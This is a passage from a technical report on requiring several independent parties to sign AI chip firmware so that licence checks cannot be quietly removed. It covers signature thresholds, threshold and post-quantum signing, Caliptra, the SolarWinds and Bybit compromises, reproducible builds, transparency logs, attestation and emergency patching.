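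If the vendor alone can sign a replacement for the code that counts signatures, it can remove the count along with the licence check. The counting algorithm therefore belongs in the boot ROM, the start-up code that manufacturers build permanently into a chip, or in firmware that needs the same approvals to change. It should run at every start, because a chip that counted signatures only during installation would not detect a different image that its owner later wrote straight into flash memory.

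### Changing the signers and the threshold

Petrie and Aarne suggest that different updates could need different numbers of signatures. New code for the whole system might need a supermajority, while a change to a settings file might need fewer signatures if the new values stay within a fixed range. With seven approvers, for example, the chip could require five signatures for new code and four for new settings. The chip would have to identify the type of update itself, and the permitted range would have to be narrow. If the settings file could slow the licence meter almost to a stop, four approvers could get around the five-signature requirement.

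Changes to the table of signers or the threshold need protection too, because anyone who can change these rules can get around the signature requirement. If new code needed four of five signatures but a new table needed only two, two signers could replace the other three signers' keys with keys they control and then sign any code.

If a new table needed all five signatures but new code needed only three, three approvers could sign code that ignored the table. The effective threshold is therefore the lower of the two numbers, and raising one above the other does not help unless the table and the counting code are in hardware that no update can change. The chip could then replace an approver's stolen key only with a spare that the manufacturer had built in.

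The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for secure software updates, divides signing among several roles. It requires support for giving each role several keys and a quorum, except for a few minor roles that use one key. TUF's *Roles and metadata* describes a root file that lists the trusted keys for each main role and how many of them must sign.

A new root file needs enough signatures to meet the thresholds set in both the old root file and the new one. The old keyholders' signatures prevent newcomers from appointing themselves, and the new keyholders' signatures show that their keys work before any device depends on them. A device that has missed several root files must check them in order, which would suit AI chips that spend months without a network connection.

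Uptane, a related standard for vehicles, also has a root role that can replace the keys of every role, including its own. *Key rotation (and explicit self-revocation)*, a proposed extension to TUF, would let a project replace its own keys and threshold if enough of its old keys signed the change.

The protection depends on how many signatures each operator requires. According to *fioctl keys tuf updates set-threshold*, a manual page for a commercial device-update service built on TUF, production releases need two signatures by default, while the root file needs one. Anyone with one root key could therefore name two new release keys and sign a release with both. The effective threshold is one until the customer raises the root threshold.

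### Who should approve firmware

A scheme could replace the vendor's signature with those of several approvers, require both, or have the licensors sign updates. The table compares these rules for a chip whose licences need signatures from three of five licensors. The comparison uses the earlier worked example's assumption that each key has an independent 2% chance of being compromised in a year.

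| Firmware rule | Who can remove the licence check | Who can block a repair | Chance of failure in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five separate approvers | Any three approvers | Any three approvers | 0.016% |
| The vendor and three of five separate approvers | The vendor and three approvers together | The vendor alone, or any three approvers | 0.008% |
| Three of the five licensors | Any three licensors | Any three licensors | 0.008% |

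Replacing the vendor's signature with those of several approvers would take away the vendor's formal control, but the vendor would still write the firmware. Without the source code, the approvers would find it hard to produce either an image that removed the licence check or a repair that the vendor did not want to make. Vendors would also have good reason to object, because a faulty image can damage chips and they will not want to honour a warranty on firmware that others can release without them.

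Requiring the vendor's signature as well as the approvers' makes the check hardest to remove. A thief with the vendor's key would still need three approvers' keys, and three dishonest approvers couldn't authorise an update without the vendor. The vendor gets a veto over repairs, which changes little in practice because nobody else is likely to write them. But if the vendor's government can order it not to sign, that government can also block every repair, even if the approvers are in five other countries.

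If the licensors also approve firmware updates, an attacker has no second group to target. Any three licensors could already keep a chip running by signing licences for it, so letting them approve firmware does not lower the effective threshold. However, licensors would need engineers who could examine firmware, or they would be signing images they did not understand.

Licensors should also use separate keys for licences and firmware. A licensor might sign thousands of licences a week, probably with an automated system, but could keep its firmware key in a safe and use it a few times a year. The Update Framework bars keys in automated use from any role that devices rely on when they decide what to install. If each licensor had two keys, the yearly risk would be between 0.008% and 0.016%, depending on how often an intruder who obtained one key also obtained the other. Each signed message should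 state its purpose, so that a chip cannot accept approval of a licence as approval of a firmware image.

A scheme could also require signatures from the vendor and three of the five licensors. This keeps the effective threshold at 3, adds no new organisations and prevents three licensors from changing the firmware without the vendor. Its main weakness is that the vendor can veto any update. It seems the best of the arrangements considered here for a new chip, unless the other licensors expect the vendor's government to block repairs.

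### Separate signatures or one joint signature

The algorithm above counts separate signatures, so it is a multi-signature scheme. The alternative is a threshold signature, which the approvers produce together from shares of one key.

The toy RSA key from the first section shows how this works. Its secret exponent was 7, and its signature for the message 4 was 16. Suppose one approver holds 3 and another holds 4, which add up to 7. The first raises the message to the third power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31. The second does the same with the fourth power and gets 25. Multiplying 31 by 25 gives 775, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33, the same signature as before. Neither approver revealed their share, and the chip cannot detect that two people signed.

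Unlike a 2-of-2 rule, a 3-of-5 rule needs shares that work in any combination of three. The usual method hides the signing key at one point on a parabola and gives each of the five approvers a different point. Any three points determine the parabola, but two do not. Three approvers can then sign an update together without ever assembling the key in one place.

| | Multi-signature | Threshold signature |
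|---|---|---|
| Creating keys | Each approver makes its own key | The approvers run a joint procedure, or a trusted dealer makes one key and splits it |
| Signing | Each approver signs alone, at any time | The approvers' computers exchange messages to produce one signature |
| Size | Grows with each signature | One ordinary signature |
| Accountability | The signatures show who approved | The signature does not usually show who took part |
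| Replacing an approver | Each chip needs a new table of keys | The approvers can issue new shares and leave chips unchanged |
| Boot code | Must count several signatures | Needs no change |

If a false firmware image appears, a multi-signature identifies the three approvers whose keys signed it, and investigators can ask each of them why. Petrie and Aarne want parties to be able to prove which updates a particular stakeholder did or did not sign. A multi-signature is itself proof that someone signed, but proving that someone did not sign would take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds their key. With a threshold signature, even proving that someone signed depends on separate records of each signing session.

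Replacing an approver is easier with a threshold signature, but the old approver may still be able to help sign. Suppose two of five approvers leave and the remaining members issue new shares of the same key. Any three of the original five could still sign together if they had kept their old shares, and the remaining members cannot verify that the two who left deleted theirs. With a multi-signature, a chip that has the new key table rejects signatures made with the old keys.

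For chips already sold, a threshold signature may be the only option, since nobody can rewrite their boot ROM to count signatures. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) includes schemes that split an existing private key into shares, so a vendor could divide the key that its chips already trust among several approvers. But the vendor once held the whole key, and no approver can be sure that it destroyed every copy. If it did, the split would protect the approvers against later theft or court orders. For new chips, the approvers can avoid this problem by creating the key together, so that no one ever holds all of it.

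### What three signatures cost in space

Requiring several signatures on each firmware update once added very little data. A signature made with ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve scheme, takes 96 bytes at a high security level, so three take 288 bytes. Newer schemes that resist quantum computers have much larger signatures.

One of these is ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024. Its strongest version, ML-DSA-87, has signatures of 4,627 bytes and public keys of 2,592 bytes, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for an open-source security block that chip companies can build into data-centre chips. Three signatures take

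3 × 4,627 = 13,881 bytes.

The chip also needs the approvers' public keys. Storing five of them would take 12,960 bytes of protected memory, so a designer would probably follow Caliptra's method for vendor keys. A Caliptra chip's fuses hold a single 48-byte hash of a list of 48-byte hashes, one for each trusted key. The firmware image carries the list and the key in use, and the chip checks both against the fuses. With five approvers, the image would carry 240 bytes of hashes, three public keys totalling 7,776 bytes and 13,881 bytes of signatures, a total of 21,897 bytes. One joint signature and its public key would take 7,219 bytes.

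Even the larger amount of signature data would add less than 1% to a firmware image of a few megabytes. The space matters more in the boot ROM's working memory, which may be small because the ROM runs before the chip's main memory is available. The signature format is also hard to change later. Caliptra's boot ROM reads one 4,628-byte field for the vendor's post-quantum signature and another for the owner's, so a rule with three approvers would need a new ROM.

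### Signing firmware against quantum attack

A large enough quantum computer could work out an RSA or elliptic-curve private key from the public key, though nobody is known to have built one. If all five approvers used ECDSA, an attacker with such a machine could forge every signature, and the *m*-of-*n* rule would give no protection. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend quantum-resistant signatures, and add that progress in AI might bring quantum computers sooner. According to Brandão and Peralta, NIST plans to stop allowing the vulnerable schemes by 2035. Some chips sold in the next few years may still be running then, with their original boot ROM.

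In 2022 the US National Security Agency told suppliers of national security systems to sign software and firmware with two other schemes, LMS and XMSS, and it has since allowed ML-DSA-87 as well. LMS and XMSS are attractive because their security depends only on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for decades. LMS signatures are also smaller than ML-DSA's, at 1,620 bytes in the version that Caliptra uses.

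LMS and XMSS build each long-term key from a large set of one-time keys, and a signer must never use one of these twice. A simplified scheme shows why. Suppose a hash has only four binary digits. For each digit, the signer prepares two secret numbers, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes hashes of all eight. To sign 0110, the signer reveals the four secrets that match those digits, and anyone can check them against the published hashes. If the signer later uses the same key for 0101, the two signatures reveal both secrets for the last two digits. An attacker can then sign 0100 and 0111, which the signer never approved.

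Real schemes are more compact, but reusing a one-time key can be just as disastrous, so the signer needs a strict record of which keys it has used. In Caliptra's version of LMS, each long-term key covers 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, one-time keys, which is plenty for firmware releases. But if a signing device breaks and its owner restores last week's backup, the device may reuse every key it has used since. To prevent this, NIST's rules forbid the hardware that holds these keys from exporting them.

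Sharing such a key among several approvers is hard for two reasons. All of them must agree on which one-time key comes next, even if some have been offline or replaced their equipment. They must also compute hashes of secret values that none of them holds in full, and standard hash functions are slow to compute jointly. Brandão and Peralta do not expect an efficient method that works for any *m* and *n* while each party stores only a little. They think the parties could conceivably store shares of every one-time key from the start.

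NIST's rules let a signer divide the one-time keys of LMS or XMSS among several devices. But each device can then sign alone, so this provides a backup without requiring several devices to approve an update.

Approvers can still use LMS in a multi-signature. Each would have its own long-term key and record, and would never need to coordinate with the others. If one approver made a mistake, an attacker might forge that approver's signature but would still need two more. Three LMS signatures take 4,860 bytes, only 233 more than a single ML-DSA-87 signature. A multi-signature with LMS is therefore a practical choice for a new chip that needs post-quantum protection now, and it identifies who signed.

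Another option is SLH-DSA, which is also based on hashes but needs no record of used keys. According to OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module*, the boot ROM of OpenTitan's Earl Grey, an open-source security chip, uses it alongside ECDSA. SLH-DSA signatures are large, however. The smallest in NIST's 2024 standard takes 7,856 bytes, so three would take 23,568.

### The state of threshold ML-DSA

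ML-DSA is better suited to joint signing, but its signing process is also awkward to share. The signer computes a candidate signature, tests whether it would leak information about the private key, and if so discards it and tries again. With ML-DSA-87 this takes 3.85 attempts on average, according to Brandão and Peralta. A group of approvers has to run the same test together without showing one another the candidates that fail.

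Several research groups published ways to do this in 2025. In January 2026, NIST invited teams to submit threshold schemes for public analysis. It wants schemes whose signatures an ordinary verifier will accept, so a chip that already checks ML-DSA would need no change. Teams must also prove that their schemes remain secure when some participants cheat, which matters for approvers who represent rival governments.

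Three teams have offered threshold versions of ML-DSA, according to NIST. Mithril and Quorus did so in the first round of previews, and TALUS in the second. PQShield's *We are speaking at MPTS 2026* lists a January talk whose title describes Mithril as an efficient scheme built from "short shares". All three teams cover key generation, so approvers might not need a dealer who briefly holds the whole key. The Mithril and TALUS teams have declared that patents may apply, which could put off vendors that want a free standard. Two other entries, Haystack and TALH, attempt threshold versions of hash-based signatures.

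The third round of previews ended on 13 October 2026. NIST had originally asked for complete submissions by 19 October but later decided to confirm the deadlines only after that round. Its initial report, planned for about 2027, may recommend further steps towards a standard but will not be one. A vendor designing a chip in December 2026 can therefore choose among research proposals for joint ML-DSA signing but has no approved method.

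Vendors can prepare for joint signing now. If a chip's boot ROM checks one ordinary ML-DSA signature instead of a separate one from each approver, a single organisation could sign at first and the approvers could take over later with a joint key. The chip would need spare key slots to switch keys, and until the switch only one organisation would approve updates.

### Hardware wallets and Caliptra

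Hardware wallets have used *m*-of-*n* firmware signing for years. The Trezor One, which the Czech company SatoshiLabs launched in 2014, treated firmware as official only if it had valid signatures from three of five keys. Its start-up code rejected any image in which one key had signed twice, whereas the algorithm described earlier skips the repeat and keeps counting. The later Trezor Model T saves space by using a single combined signature of 64 bytes, along with a code that shows which keys took part. NIST has no equivalent standard for combining ML-DSA signatures.

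As at Ledger, all the keys belong to the manufacturer, so requiring several signatures does not restrain the company itself. When signatures were missing, the Trezor One warned its owner but let them continue. A licensed AI chip would have to refuse the firmware, because its owner may be the person trying to get around the check.

Caliptra comes closer to a rule that separate organisations must sign each update. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA began the project, and its scope includes data-centre GPUs and other accelerators. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for version 2.1, requires both the chip's vendor and its owner, usually the company that runs the data centre, to sign Caliptra's firmware. The vendor vouches that the firmware is genuine, and the owner ensures that only updates it has authorised reach the chip. The specification calls this "dual signature verification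 of equal imposition".

How well the owner's signature protects the chip depends on how the chip gets the owner's key. By default, the chip reads the key from the firmware image when it powers on and keeps it until it powers off. Updates installed in between must carry signatures from both the vendor and that owner. However, someone with physical control of the machine could turn it off and on again and load a vendor-signed image with a different owner key. Caliptra includes the owner key in its attestation, so a remote checker could detect the change.

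A chip maker can close this gap by adding fuses that hold a hash of the owner's public keys. If the chip passes that hash to Caliptra, Caliptra boots only firmware signed by both the vendor and the owner whose keys match it. This is a true 2-of-2 rule, so either party can block an update. CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest* describes a similar pair of vendor and owner signatures for the chip's other firmware. CHIPS Alliance (2025) listed owner authorisation among the features of its releases and scheduled version 2.1 for September 2025.

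Caliptra gives the second signature to the data-centre company to protect it from its chip supplier. That is the wrong party for chip licensing, because a licence is meant to restrain the data-centre company. If the supplier and the data-centre company both wanted to remove a licence check, they could sign the firmware image together without asking any licensor.

### Whether outsiders can co-sign AI chip firmware today

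No vendor has publicly described an AI accelerator on sale that refuses firmware without a signature from a regulator or another outside body. Caliptra's specification covers AI accelerators but does not name any that use it. On a chip that did use it, the vendor and owner could still approve firmware together without an outside signature.

As a shortcut, a vendor could burn the hash of a key that the licensors control into the owner's fuses before selling the chip. Caliptra would then require both the vendor and the licensors to sign every image. The owner's slot accepts one post-quantum signature, so three of five licensors could jointly produce that signature once threshold ML-DSA is ready, without any change to the boot ROM. The data-centre company would lose its own say over updates. It would probably resent this, and might ask for a third slot.

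The licensors would still have to check who controls the rest of the chip. CHIPS Alliance describes a fuse that turns off rollback protection and a procedure for unlocking debugging on finished chips. Whatever the signing rule, anyone who could use either to bypass the licence check would count towards the effective threshold. CHIPS Alliance intends chip makers to adopt its reference code unmodified, so a vendor that wanted Caliptra to count several licensors' signatures separately would have to depart from the common design or persuade the alliance to change it.

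## What each signer must be able to check before signing

Suppose a vendor agreed to let three of five licensors co-sign its firmware. Before each release, they would receive a file of several megabytes, or perhaps only its hash, with a request to sign. If the licensors can't tell what the file does, all three signatures that the chip counts depend on the vendor's description of it.

Two well-documented attacks exploited signers in this position. In both, the signers kept control of their keys but approved something other than what they thought they were approving.

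### SolarWinds and Bybit

SolarWinds sells Orion, which organisations use to manage their IT systems. In October 2019 intruders tested whether they could add code to Orion, and the company unknowingly sent the test code to customers in an update, according to Krebs on Security (2021). By February 2020 the intruders were using a program called Sunspot, which waited for SolarWinds to build a new version of Orion and swapped in altered source files just before compilation. The finished product contained a backdoor of almost 4,000 lines, according to Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate*, and SolarWinds signed it as usual because the swap happened before signing.

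Google Cloud found several backdoored SolarWinds updates with valid signatures dated March to May 2020. According to Tenable's *Solorigate*, SolarWinds told the US securities regulator that December that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the backdoored software.

SolarWinds concluded that the intruders had not modified its source code repository, the master copy that its engineers work from. An engineer who read every line of it would have found nothing wrong. Requiring three managers to sign each release would not have helped if all three had relied on the repository and the company's own build servers.

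Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, already required several signatures. On 21 February 2025, its staff began a routine transfer from an offline wallet, using a web interface from the wallet provider Safe. The Lazarus hacking group had apparently taken over a Safe developer's computer and planted malware aimed at Bybit's signers, according to findings by the security firm Sygnia reported in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. The screen showed the correct address while the signers approved a different transaction. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, signed last and said that all the signers had seen the same false display. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* put the loss at $1.4 billion, and The Block at $1.5 billion.

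Bybit's signers thought they were moving money, but they had approved an upgrade to the contract, the code that controls the wallet. The new code gave the thieves control of the wallet. Firmware approvers risk a similar mistake with every release.

*Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* (Communications of the ACM) reports that the signers did not verify the full details on their hardware device. *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security* (Blockworks) advised signers to check the raw data as well as the display. For firmware, the raw data is a 64-character hash, which reveals nothing about the code. An approver can only compare it with a hash from a source they trust, and the best source is an image they built on their own computer. If all five approvers instead took the hash from the same vendor website, one intruder on that site could mislead all of them.

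### How much extra reviewers add

Suppose that an image contains a hidden backdoor and that each of five approvers, working independently, has a 30% chance of noticing it. An approver who notices refuses to sign. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the backdoor gets through if at least three approvers miss it:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

A single approver would have missed the backdoor 70% of the time, so five approvers who don't share their doubts do worse than one. The same is true whenever each approver has less than an even chance of noticing a backdoor. If the five share their findings before anyone signs, and act on them, the backdoor gets through only when all five miss it, which happens about 17% of the time.

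That improvement depends on the five approvers reviewing separately. If they share one consultant's report or run the same automated scanner, the chance goes back to 70%.

### Source, build, comparison and tests

An approver who wants an independent opinion needs four things from the vendor, beginning with the source code. Engineers can study a finished image without it, but the work is slow and they can easily miss a change of a few instructions. Source code makes review practical, but reviewers can still miss flaws. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a designer can hide subtle weaknesses even in an open design. They mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rival parties review the design together and make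 its designers justify each choice.

The SolarWinds attack shows why checking the source code is not enough. The approver also has to know that the image came from that source, which requires a reproducible build, one where anyone can compile the same source into an identical image. Ordinary builds rarely match because the compiler may record the time or a folder name, or process files in a different order on another machine. A vendor has to remove these differences and tell approvers exactly which compiler and settings it used.

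Each approver then compiles the source on their own computer and compares the hash of the result with the hash the vendor wants signed. Both hashes exclude any signatures the vendor has already attached. If an outsider had built Orion this way from the clean repository, their copy would not have matched the one SolarWinds signed, because Sunspot was not running on the outsider's machine. The check can still miss added code if every approver uses a vendor-supplied compiler that inserts it. Approvers can reduce that risk by rebuilding the compiler from its source with an unrelated compiler.

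Reading all the source for each release would take too long, so approvers also need a comparison with the last version they approved. They should make it themselves from the source files of both versions, since a vendor's summary may not match the actual changes. It should cover settings and the list of trusted keys as well as code. NVIDIA's driver 470.05 contained internal development code by mistake, and a comparison with the previous driver could well have exposed it. A comparison is less likely to reveal a change that looks harmless by itself but creates a vulnerability in combination with older code.

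Finally, approvers need to test the image on actual chips. They can let a licence run out and confirm that the chip halts, try a used licence again, and try to load older firmware. Source code does not reveal which fuses the factory blew or which test keys it left in place, as PKfail showed.

Physical tests can find other weaknesses. In *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) describe disturbing a device's main chip to try to get past its secure boot. They quickly showed that such attacks were plausible.

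Approvers can't test every chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest sampling one finished device in 1,000 and imaging some of those in detail to check that they match the design. If a factory slipped in *n* altered chips, the chance of sampling at least one is 1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>, which is about 10% for 100 chips, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. These figures assume that the tests recognise any altered chip sampled. Sampling is therefore likely to catch tampering on the scale of a large data centre but likely to miss a few dozen altered chips.

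### Closed code and partial access

Vendors have reasons to keep firmware secret. It can reveal how a chip manages its memory and divides up work, and parts of it may belong to suppliers who licensed them in confidence. These reasons are stronger when the signers are governments. China would want to read NVIDIA's source code before signing, and the United States would want to read Huawei's, but each country has chip companies that would benefit from seeing the other's code.

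Some vendors also encrypt their firmware so that only the chip can read it. An approver who signs a hash of the encrypted file can't tell what the file contains, even if they have the source code. The vendor could give approvers the encryption key and any random values used in the encryption, so that they can encrypt their own build and check that the two files match. The chip could instead decrypt the image first and check the approvers' signatures against the decrypted version. Either method works, but the approvers have to insist on one before the design is final.

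A vendor could limit what it discloses by letting approvers' engineers read the source in a secure room at its offices, with no way to take copies. The approvers would have to bring their own sealed machine to build the firmware, because a build on the vendor's computers would prove little. A vendor could also show everything to one neutral firm that all the approvers trust. This discloses less, but the approvers would again all depend on one opinion.

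A third compromise is to disclose only the code that checks licences, counts signatures and loads other firmware, which is small enough for approvers to review thoroughly. This may be nearly as good as full access if the chip's hardware prevents the secret firmware from reaching the licence check's memory. Otherwise, a few hidden instructions in the secret firmware could change the meter without altering the published code. Petrie and Aarne apply the same reasoning to their guarantee processor, which they think its designers could publish in full without exposing the accelerator's trade secrets.

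### Outside review in practice

Data-centre companies already hire outsiders to examine suppliers' firmware. In 2023 the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, launched a common scheme with Microsoft and Google so that one review could serve many customers. OCP's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (SAFE, 2023) sets out the rules.

A vendor chooses a reviewer from an OCP-approved list. The reviewer reads the source code of both the boot ROM and the updatable firmware, looking for ways to bypass secure boot, passwords or keys left in the code, and leftover debugging features. A wider review also covers the boundaries between components, and the widest adds physical attacks. Kondziela and colleagues, who carry out these reviews, also expect circuit diagrams, internal design documents and access to the vendor's experts. For a new release,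 the reviewer focuses on the changes since the last reviewed version, which the vendor supplies.

The reviewer signs a short report that identifies the firmware by its hash and lists the flaws found, with a severity score for each. The detailed report goes to the vendor, usually under a confidentiality agreement. IOActive (2026), one of the reviewing firms, offers clients the same pair of reports.

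AMD was among the first companies to prototype publishing a short report on an AI chip, its MI300X, according to the Microsoft blog post *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023). Full reports occasionally appear. NCC Group (2023) released a 71-page report on Caliptra, the open-source security block, after a review that Microsoft commissioned.

Of the schemes described here, SAFE comes closest to letting outsiders properly examine AI chip firmware, and licensors could copy much of it. But the vendor picks the reviewer and decides whether to publish the report. The vendor may also leave a flaw that needs a long repair out of the public report, typically for up to 90 days, so a licensor who relied on that report might sign an image with a known flaw. Licensors would need the detailed report and a say in choosing the reviewer.

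SAFE also has no pass mark. *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a Semiconductor Engineering article promoting one firm's review service, describes SAFE as confirming only that a competent review took place. In January 2026, OCP added a list of requirements, including rollback protection and post-quantum signatures for production firmware. A reviewer can now check a device against that list and, if it misses an item, explain whether it is still secure.

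The reviewer signs a report that the chip never receives, so the chip will run firmware that no reviewer has read, as long as the vendor signed it. Under an *m*-of-*n* rule, licensors could prevent this by withholding their signatures until they have a satisfactory review and a matching build.

### How a transparency log works

Reviews cover only the images that a vendor submits. A transparency log, a public append-only record of signed images, is meant to expose signed images that the vendor did not submit for review.

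1. The vendor sends the hash of a new image to the organisation that runs the log.
2. The log's operator adds the hash as the next entry and calculates a single number, called the root, that depends on every entry so far.
3. The operator signs the root, together with the date and the number of entries.
4. Outside organisations, called witnesses, check that the new log contains all the old entries unchanged. If so, they sign the root too.
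5. The vendor ships the image with the signed root and a short proof that the image is in the log.
6. The chip hashes the image, uses the proof to recalculate the root, and compares the result with the signed root. If they differ, or if a signature is missing, the chip refuses the image.
7. Licensors read the log regularly and ask the vendor about any entry that they don't recognise.

As a small example of how the proof works, suppose the log has four entries with the hashes 12, 7, 30 and 21. To combine two numbers, the operator triples the left one, adds the right one, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The first pair gives 43 and the second gives 14, and combining those gives a root of 46.

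To prove that the third image is in the log, the vendor supplies the hash of the neighbouring image, 21, and the combined hash of the other pair, 43. The chip hashes the third image to get 30, combines 30 with 21 to get 14, and combines 43 with 14 to get 46, which matches the log's top hash. An altered image with a hash of 31 would produce 49, so the chip would reject it.

Real logs use a proper hash function such as SHA-256, because anyone could find other numbers that fit this toy rule. The proof grows slowly as the log gets longer. For a log with a million entries, it contains about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The chip can check it without a network connection.

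Witnesses guard against an operator who keeps two versions of the log, one for the public and another that includes a secret image. If only the operator had to sign the log's root, the chip would accept a root from the secret version. With witnesses, the operator must also get enough of them to sign it. A government that secretly ordered a vendor to sign an image would have to let the image's hash appear in public, or also compel the operator and enough witnesses to sign.

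A logged image may still be bad. Because the log contains hashes rather than the images themselves, licensors also need a rule requiring the vendor to give them the image behind every entry. The code that makes the chip require proof of logging must be stored where the vendor alone can't replace it, alongside the code that counts approvers' signatures.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses a log of this kind for the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company records a measurement of all the code on those servers in a public log. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks the server's attestation and encrypts the request only for servers whose software matches a logged release, so Apple cannot secretly switch to other software and still receive data from iPhones.

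Apple also lets outsiders examine the software. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking that the log is consistent, downloading each release and running it on a Mac. Apple publishes two low-level parts of the firmware in readable form, which it had not done for any earlier product. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports that Apple publishes source code only for selected components, under a limited licence that lets researchers analyse it.

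Users still have to trust Apple for a lot. The company designs the servers' chips, signs all the code and issues the certificates that identify genuine servers, although an outside observer monitors its hardware checks. It also writes the iPhone software that consults the log. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if related software updates become available. A bad release could therefore handle requests for weeks before a researcher could read it.

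The arrangement works better for Apple than it would for chip licensing. An iPhone can withhold data from a server that fails the check, and its owner wants it to. The owner of an unlicensed AI chip already has the data and doesn't want to check anything, so the chip itself has to reject the firmware image.

### Attestation against the vendor's own list

A vendor that signs its own list of approved measurements can get around attestation by adding an image without a licence check to the list. A chip running that image then reports its firmware accurately and passes attestation.

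Passing the check shows that the vendor recognises the firmware, which the vendor's signature had already established. The check is still useful against an owner who has bypassed secure boot, because the resulting firmware would not be on the vendor's list. It gives almost no protection against the vendor itself, or against a government that can command the vendor.

Licensors can keep their own list of approved firmware measurements, adding one only after building the image themselves and requiring as many signatures for a new entry as for a licence. An image approved only by the vendor would then fail the check. Bryankel argues that SAFE and attestation together remove the need to trust a single entity, because the reviewer is independent of both the device maker and the cloud company. That works only if whoever checks the attestation report uses the reviewer's hashes, because the review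 has no effect if they use the vendor's list.

The vendor usually also issues the certificates that identify genuine chips. It could certify a key kept on an ordinary computer, which could then sign any report. To rule this out, licensors would need a list of chip keys that they had watched the factory create. Aarne and Petrie propose similar monitoring of the factories that make guarantee processors, with cameras and, for example, one representative from each major bloc on site at all times.

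### Stopping a bad image or finding it later

These controls act at different times, and for a licence check the timing matters a great deal.

| Control | Before a chip runs a bad image | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers review and build each image | Enough refusals block it | Separate signatures show who approved it |
| Public log, and the chip demands proof | Blocks images that nobody logged | Exposes bad images that somebody logged |
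| Public log, but the chip ignores it | No effect | Helps only if someone compares the chip's firmware with the log |
| Attestation against the vendor's list | No effect | Exposes firmware that the vendor did not list |
| Attestation against the licensors' list | No effect | Exposes any firmware that the licensors did not approve |

Finding a bad image after it has been signed can take months. SolarWinds' customers learned of the backdoor in December 2020, about nine months after the first bad update that Google Cloud identified, and SolarWinds revoked the signing certificate on 8 March 2021. Bybit's investigators found the cause much sooner, but the thieves had already gone. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the altered code disappeared from Safe's systems two minutes after the attack, and that copies left in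 web browsers helped to show what had happened.

A customer who discovers a backdoor will normally remove it, but a chip owner with a firmware image that skips the licence check will keep it. The risk of discovery would do little to deter a smuggler, but it may deter a vendor or government that wants to stay in a licensing agreement, because a log entry is lasting evidence against them.

Licensors can use a log to help prevent faulty firmware from being approved if the vendor logs and releases each image two weeks before the approvers sign it. Researchers who have no vote can then look for faults while the approvers can still refuse. The chip would not need to measure the two weeks, since the approvers could decline to sign any sooner.

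## Urgent patches, deadlock and lock-out

Two weeks of public scrutiny before signing suits a routine release, but it is far too long when attackers are already exploiting a firmware flaw. A vendor that signs alone can release a patch as soon as its engineers have tested it. With shared signing, enough approvers must also review the change, build the image and sign it before release. If too many refuse or have lost their keys, chips may stay unpatched or stop working.

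### How long a patch waits

Suppose that each of five approvers has a 0.9 chance of signing an urgent patch within a day, independently of the others. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chance that at least three sign in time is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991

A 4-of-5 rule removes the first term, which leaves 0.919. Under 5-of-5 only the last term counts, and the chance falls to 0.590.

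Higher thresholds also make lost keys more dangerous. The table assumes a 2% chance each year that a thief obtains a given key, and a separate 2% chance that its owner loses it.

| Rule | Patch clears within a day | Thieves get enough keys in a year | Too few keys remain to sign after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.991 | 0.008% | 0.008% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.919 | 0.00008% | 0.38% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.590 | 0.0000003% | 9.6% |

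Raising the signing threshold from 3-of-5 to 5-of-5 reduces an already tiny theft risk, but makes it more than a thousand times more likely that nobody can ever sign an update again. Theft is therefore a poor reason to raise the threshold, and a better one is the fear that a single government can command several approvers.

The delay is short if the approvers are merely slow. If each approver that has not yet signed has a 0.9 chance of signing each day, the 5-of-5 rule clears the patch with probability 0.951 by the second day and 0.995 by the third. Approvers could also keep engineers on call. If that raised their daily chance to 0.97, a 4-of-5 rule would be about as likely to clear the patch in a day as a 3-of-5 rule is at 0.9. Waiting will not produce a signature from an approver that has decided to refuse.

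A single event may also stop several approvers from acting at once. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain name system, faced this problem in 2020. A master key is used to authenticate the top level of that system. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that staff normally take the key out of secure storage once a quarter, with outside custodians present and taking part, and use it to make three months of signatures. That spring the custodians could not travel. Murphy (2020), in *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*, reports that ICANN's board warned that parts of the internet might fail in July if too few people could meet.

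ICANN relaxed its own rules so that the key-signing ceremony could go ahead. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that on 23 April a minimal group of staff met in California and acted for four custodians who had sent them their safe-deposit keys. The staff made signatures for three calendar quarters at once, which IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) lists as the ceremony's objectives.

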